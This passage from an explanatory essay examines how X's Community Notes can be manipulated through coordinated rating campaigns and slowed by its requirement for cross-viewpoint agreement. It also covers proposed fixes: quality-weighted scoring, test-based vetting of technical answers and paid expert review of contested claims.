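The system also gives people a reason to manipulate ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that falsely claimed Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim became public after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note disappeared about a day later. The request may not have caused this, but CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

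Wack and colleagues also cite simulations in which coordinated groups of 5–20% of raters could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen subjects. Even without an attack, the simulated system left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. These figures depend on assumptions about how raters behave, but they show that requiring broad agreement keeps out many good notes along with partisan ones.

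X has tried to speed up Community Notes. It announced a test of a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. AI helps write these notes, but people's ratings still decide which ones appear. If the vaccine results hold more widely, more notes alone won't solve the problem, because too few people are willing to judge the hard ones.

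Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, replace iₙ in the formula with ρᵤiₙ, where ρᵤ is larger for users whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, followed the estimated quality of notes more closely. In tests on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, the new formula needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the original to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes. Simulated attacks also moved its scores much less.

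Goyal and colleagues had to judge accuracy in that test by whether the ratings were consistent with one another, because nobody knows the true quality of most notes. A user who spots an error that almost everyone else misses could therefore look unreliable and lose influence.

### Tests for code, people for contested claims

Tests can settle much of this for technical content. A question-and-answer site could scan popular answers, test the suspicious ones and demote those that fail, much as Akhoundali and colleagues scanned file servers and then attacked them. It could then rank the remaining answers by votes, as in Fischer and colleagues' simpler method.

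Such a site could also let readers attach a test that an answer fails. A test from one reader who knew that 999,999 bytes should display as "1.0 MB" could then count for more than a thousand upvotes. A working attack on the Node.js file server would have been another useful test. Tests would still miss cases that no one thinks of, as they do when developers use them to train language models. Readers would still have to judge whether an explanation is clear.

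Most contested claims have no test that both sides would accept. Agreement across viewpoints is more useful for these claims, especially for adding context that people on both sides will read. It is a weaker basis for deciding how widely a post should spread, because people can split over a true statement or nearly all like a false one. Still, X was testing a way to highlight posts liked by people who normally disagree in June 2025, according to CJR. The threshold that Li and Gao proposed for X doesn't require agreement, but it counts replies and quotes, which also don't show whether a claim is true.

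Some claims are both technical and contested. Checking whether a vaccine causes a particular injury, for example, may mean reading several studies, and volunteers can choose to rate something easier. Platforms probably need to pay experts to check these claims. Experts can't check everything, so a platform could use engagement to find the posts that many people are about to see and send those to the experts first.
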